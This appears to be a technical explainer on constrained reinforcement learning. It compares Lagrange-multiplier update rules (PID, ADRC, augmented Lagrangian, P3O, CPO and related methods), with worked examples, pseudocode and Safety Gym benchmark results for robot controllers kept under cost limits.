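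In SPEED, adding a proportional gain of 4 to the run above changes the speeds to 4, 3.5, 3.25 and so on towards 3, and the robot never drops below the limit. Stooke and colleagues show that, for small steps, the policy moves like a weight on a spring with friction. In SPEED, the curvature of the reward gives a friction of 2, and the proportional term raises it to 2 + K_P, here 6, which damps the swings. The resting point stays the same because the proportional term is zero there.

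Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym, on robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged one with 12 joints. On a task where the four-legged robot had to press buttons, the cost under plain dual ascent oscillated at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200. A proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations.

They also varied K_I over a wide range on four tasks, averaging four runs per setting, and added up all the violations during training. Proportional control reduced this total on every task as long as K_I was below 0.1. A high K_I on its own also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. In one demonstration, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

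The gains, like the step size, depend on units. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the correct multiplier grows tenfold and the gains must too. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence. With this rescaling, training on the point robot's goal task followed nearly the same course whether rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 or 10.

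The proportional and derivative terms respond to single batches, so they also pass noise on to the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms. Sohrabi and colleagues leave out the derivative and apply a moving average to the proportional term. Their method was the only one in the support vector machine test that found the correct multipliers. However, all the methods classified the training data perfectly, so the swings did not visibly reduce accuracy in that test.

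### Estimating the disturbance

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID control remains fragile because training keeps changing how the cost responds to the multiplier. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering. ADRC treats everything other than the multiplier that affects the cost, such as reward learning and chance, as a single disturbance, which it estimates and cancels.

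The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and tightens towards d:

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d) e^(−ct) + (v₀ + c(C₀ − d)) t e^(−ct)

C₀ is the initial cost, v₀ is its initial rate of change and c is the tightening speed. If the cost starts at 60 with v₀ = 0, the limit is 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 51 at time 10, 32 at time 30 and 26 at time 50. The multiplier therefore doesn't have to remove all the excess cost at once.

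To estimate the disturbance, the program compares how the cost actually changed with how the multiplier should have changed it. A number ω sets how quickly the estimate adapts. If e = C − r is the distance from the target and dots mark rates of change, the multiplier is

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂) e + (k₂ + ω) ė + ωk₁ ∫ e dt − r̈

with a floor at zero in practice. The gains k₁ and k₂ are for the designer to choose. (The paper's model of the cost has the multiplier pushing the cost up. The formula follows only if that sign is reversed.)

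The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral control. If the target stayed at d, this would be a PID rule with linked gains, so the new elements are the moving target and a method for setting ω. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω from how sharply the cost curve bends. The program estimates this curvature during training with a formula that divides by the change in cost between two measurements, so two nearly equal measurements could make the estimate very large.

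They compared the three rules with four learning algorithms on two navigation tasks. PPO and TRPO learn only from fresh data, while TD3 and DDPG also reuse old data. The table gives the percentage of training in which the policy broke the limit:

| Algorithm | CarPush: plain | PID | ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
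| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every case, but the relative reduction compared with PID ranged from 3% to 42%. The paper's headline figures are larger, with reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These match a single setting from a sensitivity test, PPO on RacecarGoal with k₁ = 0.01, compared with PID. With k₁ = 1, the violation rate on the same task was 70%, not far below PID's 79%, so ADRC still needs tuning.

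Removing either new element made the method less effective. PPO on RacecarGoal broke the limit in 33% of training with the full method, 54% without ω and 65% without the moving target. Most of these results describe behaviour during training, but Zhang and colleagues also tested finished policies on a swimming robot. There, ADRC cut PPO's violation rate from 28% to 14% and reduced its reward slightly, from 30.1 to 29.4. With TRPO, ADRC improved both the violation rate and the reward.

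### The augmented Lagrangian

PID and ADRC change how the program updates the multiplier. The augmented Lagrangian instead changes the score that the policy maximises, by adding a squared penalty to the multiplier term. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell each proposed the method in 1969, for limits that a solution must meet exactly.

An inequality limit, g ≤ 0, needs one more step. Let p ≥ 0 be the unused allowance, so that g + p = 0. The score is then

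R − λ(g + p) − (ρ/2)(g + p)²

where ρ is the strength of the squared penalty (not PPO's probability ratio, which has the same symbol). For any policy, the program can work out the best p by hand. The score is highest when g + p = −λ/ρ, but p cannot be negative, so this is possible only if g is at or below −λ/ρ. Otherwise the best p is zero. Both cases fit into one formula:

R − (1/2ρ) [ max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ² ]

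The squared term is a hinge, max(0, λ + ρg), whose corner has shifted from the limit to an excess of g = −λ/ρ. The hinge's value is also the slope of the penalty with respect to g. The slope is zero below the corner, reaches λ at the limit, and keeps rising beyond it. With λ = 0, the penalty is the ordinary squared hinge, which always lets the policy exceed the limit slightly. The multiplier removes that error by giving the penalty the right slope at the limit.

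Once the policy has maximised this score, the new multiplier is the price it has just paid:

new λ = max(0, λ + ρg)

In SPEED with ρ = 2, the best speed is where the reward's slope equals the price, 10 − 2x = λ + 2(x − 3), which gives x = 4 − λ/4. Starting from λ = 0:

| Round | Speed | Excess | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 0.125 | 3.75 |

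The distance between the multiplier and 4 halves each time. For any ρ, it shrinks by a factor of

1/(1 + ρ/2)

per round. This is 1/2 for ρ = 2, 1/6 for ρ = 10 and 1/51 for ρ = 100. The factor is always between 0 and 1, so the multiplier never overshoots. Plain dual ascent, by contrast, overshoots at any step size above 2 and cycles endlessly at 4. No positive ρ can produce such a cycle, provided the robot finds the exact best speed in every round.

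For a robot that learns by gradient steps, a large ρ has the same drawback as a heavily weighted squared hinge. Any gradient step size above 2/(2 + ρ) makes the speed swing more widely with each step.

The squared term also helps with Two Routes, where plain dual ascent flips between always taking A and always taking B. With the augmented Lagrangian applied to the average cost and ρ = 2, 45% of trips take B in the first round, and the multiplier rises to 1. In the next round the share falls to exactly 40% and stays there. The penalty for each additional unit of cost now rises with the average cost, so different mixtures of A and B no longer score the same. A penalty on the cost of each trip would not have this effect.

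#### How it relates to PID control

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that proportional-integral control and the augmented Lagrangian are closely related. In the SPEED run with a proportional gain of 4, the effective multiplier was the running sum of excesses plus 4 times the current excess, g. Under an augmented Lagrangian with ρ = 4, it is λ + 4g. If λ is the running sum, the two effective multipliers are equal, and so are the robot's steps.

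The two methods follow the same path for equality limits if they start from matching values. Their paths can differ for inequality limits because the methods apply their floors at zero at different points in the calculation, but under standard conditions both settle at the same solutions.

These include solutions that plain dual ascent cannot reach. In the earlier problem of minimising cos x with sin x at or below 0.6, the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier has a local maximum at the constrained optimum, but descent can only settle at a local minimum. The curvature there is −1.25, and the squared penalty adds 0.64ρ, so any ρ above about 1.95 turns the maximum into a minimum. A proportional gain of the same size has the same effect. But too high a gain slows training, and nobody knows the threshold in advance.

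The equivalence holds only if the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update, but PPO makes several passes over each batch. During those passes, a PID multiplier stays fixed, while the augmented Lagrangian's effective multiplier changes with the estimated cost of the new policy. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases.

#### Augmented Lagrangians in PPO

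Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) built the augmented Lagrangian into PPO in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, APPO, estimates both reward and cost with PPO's clipped objective and puts the cost estimate inside the shifted hinge. They show that near the optimum, cost exceeds its limit by roughly (λ* − λ)/ρ, so a larger ρ keeps violations small while the multiplier λ is still short of its optimal value λ*.

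APPO raises ρ by a constant factor whenever a measure of the distance from the limit exceeds 1/ρ. This threshold shrinks as ρ grows, so noise in the measured cost can keep triggering increases, and the published algorithm has no upper bound on ρ.

Dai and colleagues tested eight tasks. The table compares APPO with three other methods on the four hardest, each with a limit of 25. P3O is the hinge method from the section on penalty weights, and each cell gives reward and cost:

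| Task | APPO | Plain multiplier | PID | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 23.6, 24.3 | 16.2, 22.2 | 11.3, 24.8 | 18.4, 21.8 |
| Car Goal | 28.1, 18.5 | 28.1, 20.2 | 15.5, 24.2 | 20.0, 15.3 |
| Point Button | 8.6, 20.4 | 6.6, 17.8 | 2.3, 20.1 | 7.0, 24.5 |
| Car Button | 2.2, 23.9 | 1.8, 23.9 | 1.0, 20.7 | 1.0, 17.9 |

APPO matched or beat the other methods here, and all of them met the limit on average. But the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 24.3 ± 19.7 for APPO's cost on Point Goal. PID earned less reward than the plain multiplier on all four tasks. Dai and colleagues describe PID as hard to apply in practice because its three gains are sensitive and take a long time to tune.

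They also tuned several methods on Point Goal at a limit of 50 and then lowered the limit to 25 without retuning. APPO adapted to the new limit. A version without the multiplier, leaving just a squared hinge, controlled the cost less precisely.

Two recent methods use related penalties. CSPO keeps an ordinary multiplier and adds a squared hinge that starts at the limit. It divides this penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction is weaker where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot. In SPEED, this makes the correction's strength independent of the cost's units, although the multiplier's step size still depends on them.

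*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies the augmented Lagrangian to diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The multiplier was steadier than with the standard Lagrangian, and the policy reached the limit much sooner. In a timing test with an ordinary policy, the extra term added no measurable training time.

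### A separate multiplier for each state

Ma and colleagues' network, which outputs a separate multiplier for each state, oscillated when they trained it with dual ascent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a network makes the swings worse. Changing its output for one state also changes the output for similar states, so an overshoot near an obstacle spreads to nearby safe states. And when the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, the network can lose the high multiplier it learned for that area.

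Their method, ALaM, applies the augmented Lagrangian in every state x. F(x) is the predicted future cost from that state minus a small tolerance, and the policy pays a price of max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)). Ordinary dual ascent would push the network's parameters in the direction of the excess, but that doesn't change each multiplier by the intended amount. ALaM computes the intended value for each state,

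target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

and trains the network to match it, as in ordinary supervised learning. The program does this once every 200 policy updates, with five small training steps each time. It raises ρ by 1% at a time when violations are too large, up to a cap of 5.

The experiments use a tolerance of 0.1. With a tolerance of zero, the targets could only rise, because predicted cost is never negative.

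Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to correct values, but they assume that the reward is concave and the cost is convex in the policy, and that each policy update finds the exact optimum. They acknowledge that the usual way of making such problems convex does not easily extend to limits on every state.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, ALaM had a better overall balance of reward and cost than the other methods tested, which included a PID multiplier, a single-multiplier version of the augmented Lagrangian and the earlier multiplier network. When Zhang and colleagues kept ALaM's squared penalty but trained its multiplier network by dual ascent instead of on supervised targets, training oscillated more, so the supervised targets account for part of the improvement.

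The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As a robot's speed increased, the multipliers rose around an obstacle, where the robot would need more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, which the robot would leave sooner. The earlier network gave high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed.

### Comparing fixed, gradient and PID multipliers

Most of these comparisons come from papers that introduced a new method. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) compares existing methods, using PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit.

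For each task, they first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. From the resulting costs, they read off the multiplier that should meet each of two limits. They then compared this fixed multiplier with plain dual ascent (the "gradient" rule) and a PID rule at both limits. With ten runs of 35 million steps per setting, the study took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. Each cell gives the average reward and cost over the last 5% of training:

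| Task | Limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 | Fixed |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 | PID |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 | Gradient |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8, 25.48 | 22.8, 25.52 | 24.7, 30.84 | None |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 | Gradient |
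| PointButton | 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 | PID |
| PointPush | 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 | 2.0, 10.7 | Gradient |
| PointPush | 25 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1292, 6.3 | 1683, 24.5 | 1444, 26.6 | Gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 1980, 429 | 1683, 358 | 1713, 347 | PID |
| Walker | 25 | 2669, 3.0 | 3128, 22.6 | 3132, 29.8 | Gradient |
| Walker | 400 | 4334, 410 | 3400, 382 | 4089, 418 | Gradient |
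| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2862, 4.8 | 2746, 22.3 | 2965, 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4089, 284 | 2940, 315 | 3366, 387 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2602, 0.5 | 3387, 27.8 | 3332, 18.6 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4023, 506 | 2727, 323 | 2204, 377 | Gradient |

The gradient rule came first in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, but the fixed and gradient multipliers did so by only about 2%, which is within the variation between runs.

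The fixed multiplier did poorly even though it was chosen from 250 training runs per task. It broke the limit in seven cases and stayed far below it in several others. Spoor and colleagues attribute this partly to the smoothing of their cost curves. Even so, a designer who reads a multiplier off such a curve can miss the limit by a wide margin.

The results are less informative about PID because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, which has no derivative term. The proportional term was also tiny, since an excess of 50 added only 0.005 to a multiplier whose correct value was usually around 1 or more. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.1 to 1, although the two programs may scale costs differently.

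The small integral gain may explain the high costs on PointGoal. At a limit of 10, the multiplier started at 1 and had to reach about 4.67. With a gain of 0.0001, the cost above the limit must total 36,700 to produce that increase, or an average of 21 in each of the 1,750 training rounds if the program updates the multiplier once per round. The final cost of 27.5 was still 17.5 above the limit, which suggests the multiplier rose too slowly rather than swinging.

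Spoor and colleagues also used the 25 fixed multipliers to draw a curve for each task, showing the reward the policies achieved at each level of cost. The curve's slope at a given cost limit is the correct multiplier for that limit, so tightening the limit loses the most reward where the curve is steepest. On PointCircle, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On PointButton, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve was steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again.

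The ranking of methods often changed with the limit. On PointPush, only the gradient rule met a limit of 10, and only PID met a limit of 25. A benchmark with one limit per task can therefore favour a method by accident. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least one limit on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part, such as 20 and 150 for PointCircle, 15 and 40 for PointGoal, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

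## Training a robot controller under a limit

PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and P3O adds a hinge penalty. Both train a robot over a few hundred iterations. In each iteration, they run the policy, measure its reward and cost, and adjust the policy. They differ only in how they make that adjustment.

PPO-Lagrangian dates from the 2019 Safety Gym paper, in which Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate *safe exploration*, which means learning by trial and error without doing too much damage. They trained several constrained algorithms on the paper's new tasks to provide baselines for later work. OpenAI wanted the tasks to show both how well an algorithm avoids harmful mistakes during training and how good its final policy is.

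### From episodes to advantages

Each iteration starts with a batch of episodes. In the Safety Gym experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who developed P3O, each batch had 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 steps in total. Training lasted 10 million steps, or about 333 iterations.

The program then adds up the cost of each episode and averages the totals. It uses this average to decide whether the policy is over the limit, but the average is noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 25, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 4.6, so a policy with a true average cost of 25 will often measure 21 or 29.

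Next, the program fits the reward critic and the cost critic to the discounted totals that followed each state in the batch.

The critics' predictions give the advantages. Most programs use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the error in a single prediction. For cost, this is

eₜ = cₜ + γ V_c(sₜ₊₁) − V_c(sₜ)

Suppose the cost critic predicts 3 before a step, the step costs 1, and the critic predicts 2.5 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 2.475 − 3 = 0.475, so the action turned out costlier than expected. GAE adds the errors of later steps with shrinking weights. Zhang and colleagues shrink them by 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.96 per step, so the cost advantage is

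A_C = eₜ + 0.96 eₜ₊₁ + 0.92 eₜ₊₂ + …

The reward advantage A_R comes from the same formula with rewards and the reward critic.

This formula should use the predictions the critics made during the episodes. A critic that has just trained on the batch has partly memorised the batch's totals, so the advantages would be too small. If the program stores the earlier predictions, it can fit the critics at any point in the iteration, though P3O's published version fits them last.

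### The PPO-Lagrangian update

PPO-Lagrangian merges the two advantages into one:

A = A_R − λ A_C

An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5 has a combined advantage of 0.5 at λ = 3, so training makes it more likely. At λ = 5 the combined advantage is −0.5, and training makes the same action less likely. The rest is ordinary PPO. With ρ again the ratio between an action's new and old probability, the loss is

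−E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

A large multiplier λ makes the combined advantage large, which makes the policy's steps large too. *CSPO* describes a remedy from the PID method, which is to divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, reward then has a weight of 0.1 and cost has a weight of 0.9. Cost still has nine times the weight of reward, but the two weights always add up to 1, however large λ becomes.

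After the policy update, dual ascent changes the multiplier. With a measured cost of 35, a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.5. The whole iteration looks like this:

```
repeat:
    run the policy for a batch of episodes
    C    <- average cost per episode
    A_R  <- reward advantages
    A_C  <- cost advantages
    fit the reward critic and the cost critic
    A    <- (A_R - lambda * A_C) / (1 + lambda)
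    for several passes over the batch:
        rho  <- new probability / old probability
        loss <- -mean( min(rho * A, clip(rho) * A) )
        take a gradient step on the policy
        stop early if the policy has moved too far
    lambda <- max(0, lambda + eta * (C - d))
```

The last line uses the measured cost, not the critic's prediction, so a biased cost critic can slow training but cannot shift the limit. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) follows the same rule in a harder setting, where several robots carry one load and share one limit. If the load hits an obstacle, assigning every robot the same cost can leave them deadlocked. *SafeDiSTL* therefore divides the cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the collision, and updates each robot using its own share. The multiplier update still uses the episode's total cost.

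### The P3O update

P3O predicts, during the update, what the new policy will cost, and puts a hinge on the prediction. The prediction rests on an identity. For an old and a new policy,

C(new) − C(old) = E[A_C] / (1 − γ)

where the average is over the states and actions of the new policy, and the advantages are those of the old one. The program has data only from the old policy. The ratio ρ corrects for the new policy's different choice of actions, and P3O ignores the difference in states. The predicted excess is then C(old) − d + E[ρA_C]/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the quantity inside the hinge:

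E[ρA_C] + (1 − γ)(C − d)

The first term is the predicted change in cost and the second is an offset that records how far the old policy was from the limit. With clipping, the full loss is

−E[ min(ρA_R, clip(ρ) A_R) ] + κ max(0, E[ max(ρA_C, clip(ρ) A_C) ] + (1 − γ)(C − d))

The average is inside the hinge, so P3O enforces a limit on average cost. In the program, only the inner loop changes:

```
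    for several passes over the batch:
        rho    <- new probability / old probability
        loss_R <- -mean( min(rho * A_R, clip(rho) * A_R) )
        change <- mean( max(rho * A_C, clip(rho) * A_C) )
        loss_C <- change + (1 - gamma) * (C - d)
        loss   <- loss_R + kappa * max(0, loss_C)
        take a gradient step on the policy
        kappa  <- min(growth * kappa, kappa_max)   # or keep it fixed
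        stop early if the policy has moved too far
```

#### Why the cost term takes a maximum

PPO's clipping is deliberately pessimistic. Of two estimates of the reward, it uses the lower. For a cost, the pessimistic estimate is the higher one, so the minimum becomes a maximum. The table shows what this does with ε = 0.2:

| Cost advantage | Ratio ρ | ρA_C | Clipped | Maximum | Effect on training |
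|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (costly action) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No gain from making it rarer still |
| +1 (costly action) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Still pushes it down |
| −1 (cost-saving action) | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.2 | No gain from making it more common still |
| −1 (cost-saving action) | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | Still pushes it up |

A minimum would reverse all four rows. In the second row it would give 1.2, with no slope, so a costly action that had become much more likely by mistake would stay that way for the rest of the update. In the third row, the program could keep lowering its estimated cost by making one action more common, using data from a policy that rarely took it. PPO-Lagrangian needs no maximum, because cost enters its combined advantage with a minus sign.

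#### One update in numbers

Take γ = 0.99, a measured cost of 35, a limit of 25 and a weight of 20. The offset is 0.01 × (35 − 25) = 0.1. At the start of the update the policy has not changed, so the predicted change is zero and the penalty is 20 × 0.1 = 2. As the update proceeds, the numbers develop like this:

| Predicted change, E[ρA_C] | Predicted cost | Inside the hinge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
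| 0 | 35 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| −0.04 | 31 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| −0.10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.13 | 22 | −0.03 | 0 |

The penalty switches off when the predicted change reaches −0.1, which corresponds to 0.1/0.01 = 10 units of cost, the full excess over the limit. Until then, apart from clipping, P3O follows the same gradient as an undivided PPO-Lagrangian update with a multiplier of 20. It then optimizes only reward, as plain PPO does, until the predicted cost rises back to the limit.

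PPO-Lagrangian has no such switch. A multiplier that starts at 2 stays at 2 in every pass over the batch, however much the policy improves, and then rises to 2.5 because the policy that collected the batch was at 35.

The prediction also lets the hinge act before the robot exceeds the limit, which partly answers the complaint that a hinge does nothing until afterward. With a measured cost of 24, the offset is −0.01 and the update starts without a penalty. If pursuing reward raises the predicted change above +0.01, the penalty applies even though no batch has yet exceeded the limit.

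All of this assumes that 35 and 25 are discounted costs. If they are plain counts over 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, the right offset is 0.01, not 0.1. A program that uses 0.1 with plain counts keeps the penalty on until the update is predicted to remove about 100 unsafe steps. Since there are only 35 to remove, the penalty stays on for the entire update, and the next batch's cost may be far below the limit.

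### Putting reward and cost on the same scale

The effect of a weight of 20 depends on how large the two advantages are. Zhang and colleagues used this weight with the normalisation described earlier, which subtracts the advantages' average and divides by their standard deviation.

In the original units, the weight still varies. If σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages, a weight of κ on normalised advantages acts like

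κ σ_R / σ_C

on the raw ones. With σ_R = 1 and σ_C = 0.5, a weight of 20 acts like 40. If the robot becomes safer and σ_C falls to 0.1, it acts like 200. A hinge can tolerate this drift as long as the weight stays above the correct multiplier, although a very high weight makes training rougher. For a Lagrange multiplier the drift is more of a nuisance, since the right value keeps moving and dual ascent has to follow it. There is a second problem when unsafe steps are very rare: σ_C is then close to zero, and dividing by it blows up small errors in the cost critic to the size of a real signal.

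Normalising also upsets the offset. With σ_C = 0.5, a normalised change of −0.1 is a raw change of only −0.05, so the penalty in the example would switch off at a predicted cost of 30 instead of 25. The remedy is to convert the offset too. If μ is the average that the program subtracted, the offset becomes

( (1 − γ)(C − d) + μ ) / σ_C

or 0.2 in the example when μ is zero. P3O's published loss does not include this correction.

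With ε = 0.2, clipping also prevents any action from contributing a predicted cost reduction of more than 0.2 times the size of its advantage. Normalised advantages that follow a bell curve have an average size of about 0.8, so the predicted change cannot go below about −0.16. If the program leaves the offset unconverted, any excess above 16 keeps the penalty on for every pass. This is reasonable far from the limit, where the robot should be reducing its cost anyway.

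When the measured cost is close to the limit, sampling noise can determine whether the penalty is on. PPO usually computes each gradient step on a minibatch, and *CSPO* used minibatches of 512 time steps. The average of 512 independent normalised advantages has a standard error of 0.044. At a measured cost of 27 the offset is only 0.02, so the penalty would be off in about a third of minibatches before the policy had changed. Computing the predicted change on the whole batch avoids this but requires more computation per gradient step.

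#### Raising the weight during training

Under the rising schedule in the pseudocode, a weight that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per gradient step reaches a cap of 20 after 32 steps. The published rule never lowers the weight, so it stays at the cap for the rest of training unless the programmer resets it at the start of each iteration. Without a reset, the schedule differs from a fixed weight only in those first 32 steps.

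#### Several limits

PPO-Lagrangian gives each limit its own multiplier and cost critic. P3O also needs a cost critic for each limit, but all its hinges share a single weight. A cost whose units require a large weight can therefore raise the weight on all the others, which is another reason to normalise each cost separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested two limits at once on a navigation task in which the robot had to avoid hazards and pillars. The limits were 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. When they trained the robot with only one limit, it met that limit and exceeded the other. When they trained it with both, it ended up within both limits but earned less reward.

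The two limits also mattered at different times. At first the robot drove through hazards constantly but rarely touched a pillar, because random movement rarely took it that far. As it learned to drive faster, the pillar limit became the harder one to meet. Each hinge penalty took effect when its own cost rose, without any change to the settings.

#### How wrong the prediction can be

The worst-case error in P3O's loss grows with the weight, as the section on penalty weights explained. In full, the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove is

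(1 + κm) · γ a √(2δ) / (1 − γ)

Here m is the number of limits, δ is the KL divergence between the old and new policy, and a is the largest average advantage the new policy has in any state. Each update stops when δ reaches 0.01. With γ = 0.99, one limit and a weight of 20, the bound is then 21 × 14 = 294 times a, while the offset in the example was 0.1. The bound is too loose to predict the actual error.

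The formula is still useful for comparing settings. Lowering the weight to 2 would reduce the bound to 3 × 14 = 42 times a, a seventh of its current value. Adding a second limit with a weight of 20 would instead nearly double the current bound.

### CPO, CRPO and FCPO

Three other methods solve the same problem in ways that make the hinge and the multiplier easier to place.

**Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)**, which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and meets the limit. It replaces reward and cost with linear approximations, which turns each update into a small problem with a known solution. In SPEED, where the limit is 3, suppose an update may change the speed by at most 0.3. From a speed of 2.9, CPO moves to 3. From 4, it cannot reach the limit in one update, so it ignores reward and slows down by the full 0.3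 each time, to 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1. The next update brings it to 3.

CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update, so nobody has to tune one. The straight-line approximations are exact for cost in SPEED but not for a neural network, and the errors often leave CPO slightly over the limit. The distance measure also requires calculations with a large matrix. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these calculations made training 22% to 32% slower.

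**CRPO**, from 2021, is the simplest of the three. As Tomilin and colleagues describe it, the program takes a step that improves reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step that reduces cost if not. It uses no weight or multiplier.

SPEED shows how CRPO enforces a limit without Lagrange multipliers. Suppose each step changes the speed by 0.01 times a slope. At a speed of 3, the reward's slope is 4, so a reward step raises the speed to 3.04. The cost's slope is 1, so each cost step lowers the speed by 0.01, and four cost steps bring it back to 3. CRPO therefore takes four cost steps for every reward step, a ratio equal to the correct multiplier, 4. The speed never quite settles, because CRPO keeps alternating between the two kinds of step.

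Sun and colleagues' **Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO)** starts from the same hinge as P3O, but they argue that the hinge's corner makes training unstable. They add a *slack variable*, an extra number that absorbs any excess, and apply the hinge to that variable. FCPO then uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which cycles through three small problems to update the policy, the slack variable and a multiplier in turn.

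The slack problem has an exact solution. Substituting it into the multiplier's update gives

new λ = min(κ, max(0, λ + s g))

where s is the strength of a squared penalty and g the estimated excess. FCPO is therefore an augmented Lagrangian with its multiplier capped at the hinge weight. This fits the finding that FCPO's results hardly changed when Sun and colleagues varied κ from 5 to 40. A cap makes no difference as long as the multiplier settles below it.

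### What P3O achieved in 2022

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other methods on two small tasks. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running round a circle of radius 10, but pays a cost on each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. In PointGather, a simple robot collects apples and has to avoid bombs. FOCOPS, the fourth method, is a cheaper relative of CPO that does keep a multiplier. Each number is an average over five runs:

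| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 254 | 46 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| FOCOPS | 232 | 35 | 3.14 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214 | 58 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 190 | 28 | 3.49 | 0.48 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks because it used nearly all of the permitted cost. PPO-Lagrangian left almost half of it unused on AntCircle, and CPO broke both limits. P3O's 0.51 on PointGather is also over the limit, but by much less than the margin of error, 0.10. The AntCircle curves also looked stable across different weights and limits.

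PPO-Lagrangian may have done badly because of its settings. It ran with a single starting multiplier (1) and a single learning rate (0.05), and Zhang and colleagues note that it is sensitive to both. With a better-tuned multiplier, the controller might have used more of the 50 it was allowed.

### Later comparisons

The most detailed recent comparison is in *CSPO* (June 2026), which tested twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. CSPO is PPO-Lagrangian with an added squared hinge, scaled by the steepness of the cost. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the share of the excess that a full correction would aim to remove, so at a cost of 35 and α = 0.3 the target is 32. With α = 0 the method is PPO-Lagrangian again, so the difference between the two is the effect of the hinge. The last two columns give the average number of iterations it took to get back within the limit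 after a breach:

| Task | CSPO: reward, cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | Recovery, CSPO | Recovery, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3232, 24.5 | 3134, 24.3 | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 6497, 18.0 | 6415, 25.5 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 2008, 15.5 | 1841, 24.6 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 1692, 7.1 | 607, 22.6 | 2.3 | 20.7 |
| Swimmer | 91, 4.8 | 64, 30.5 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
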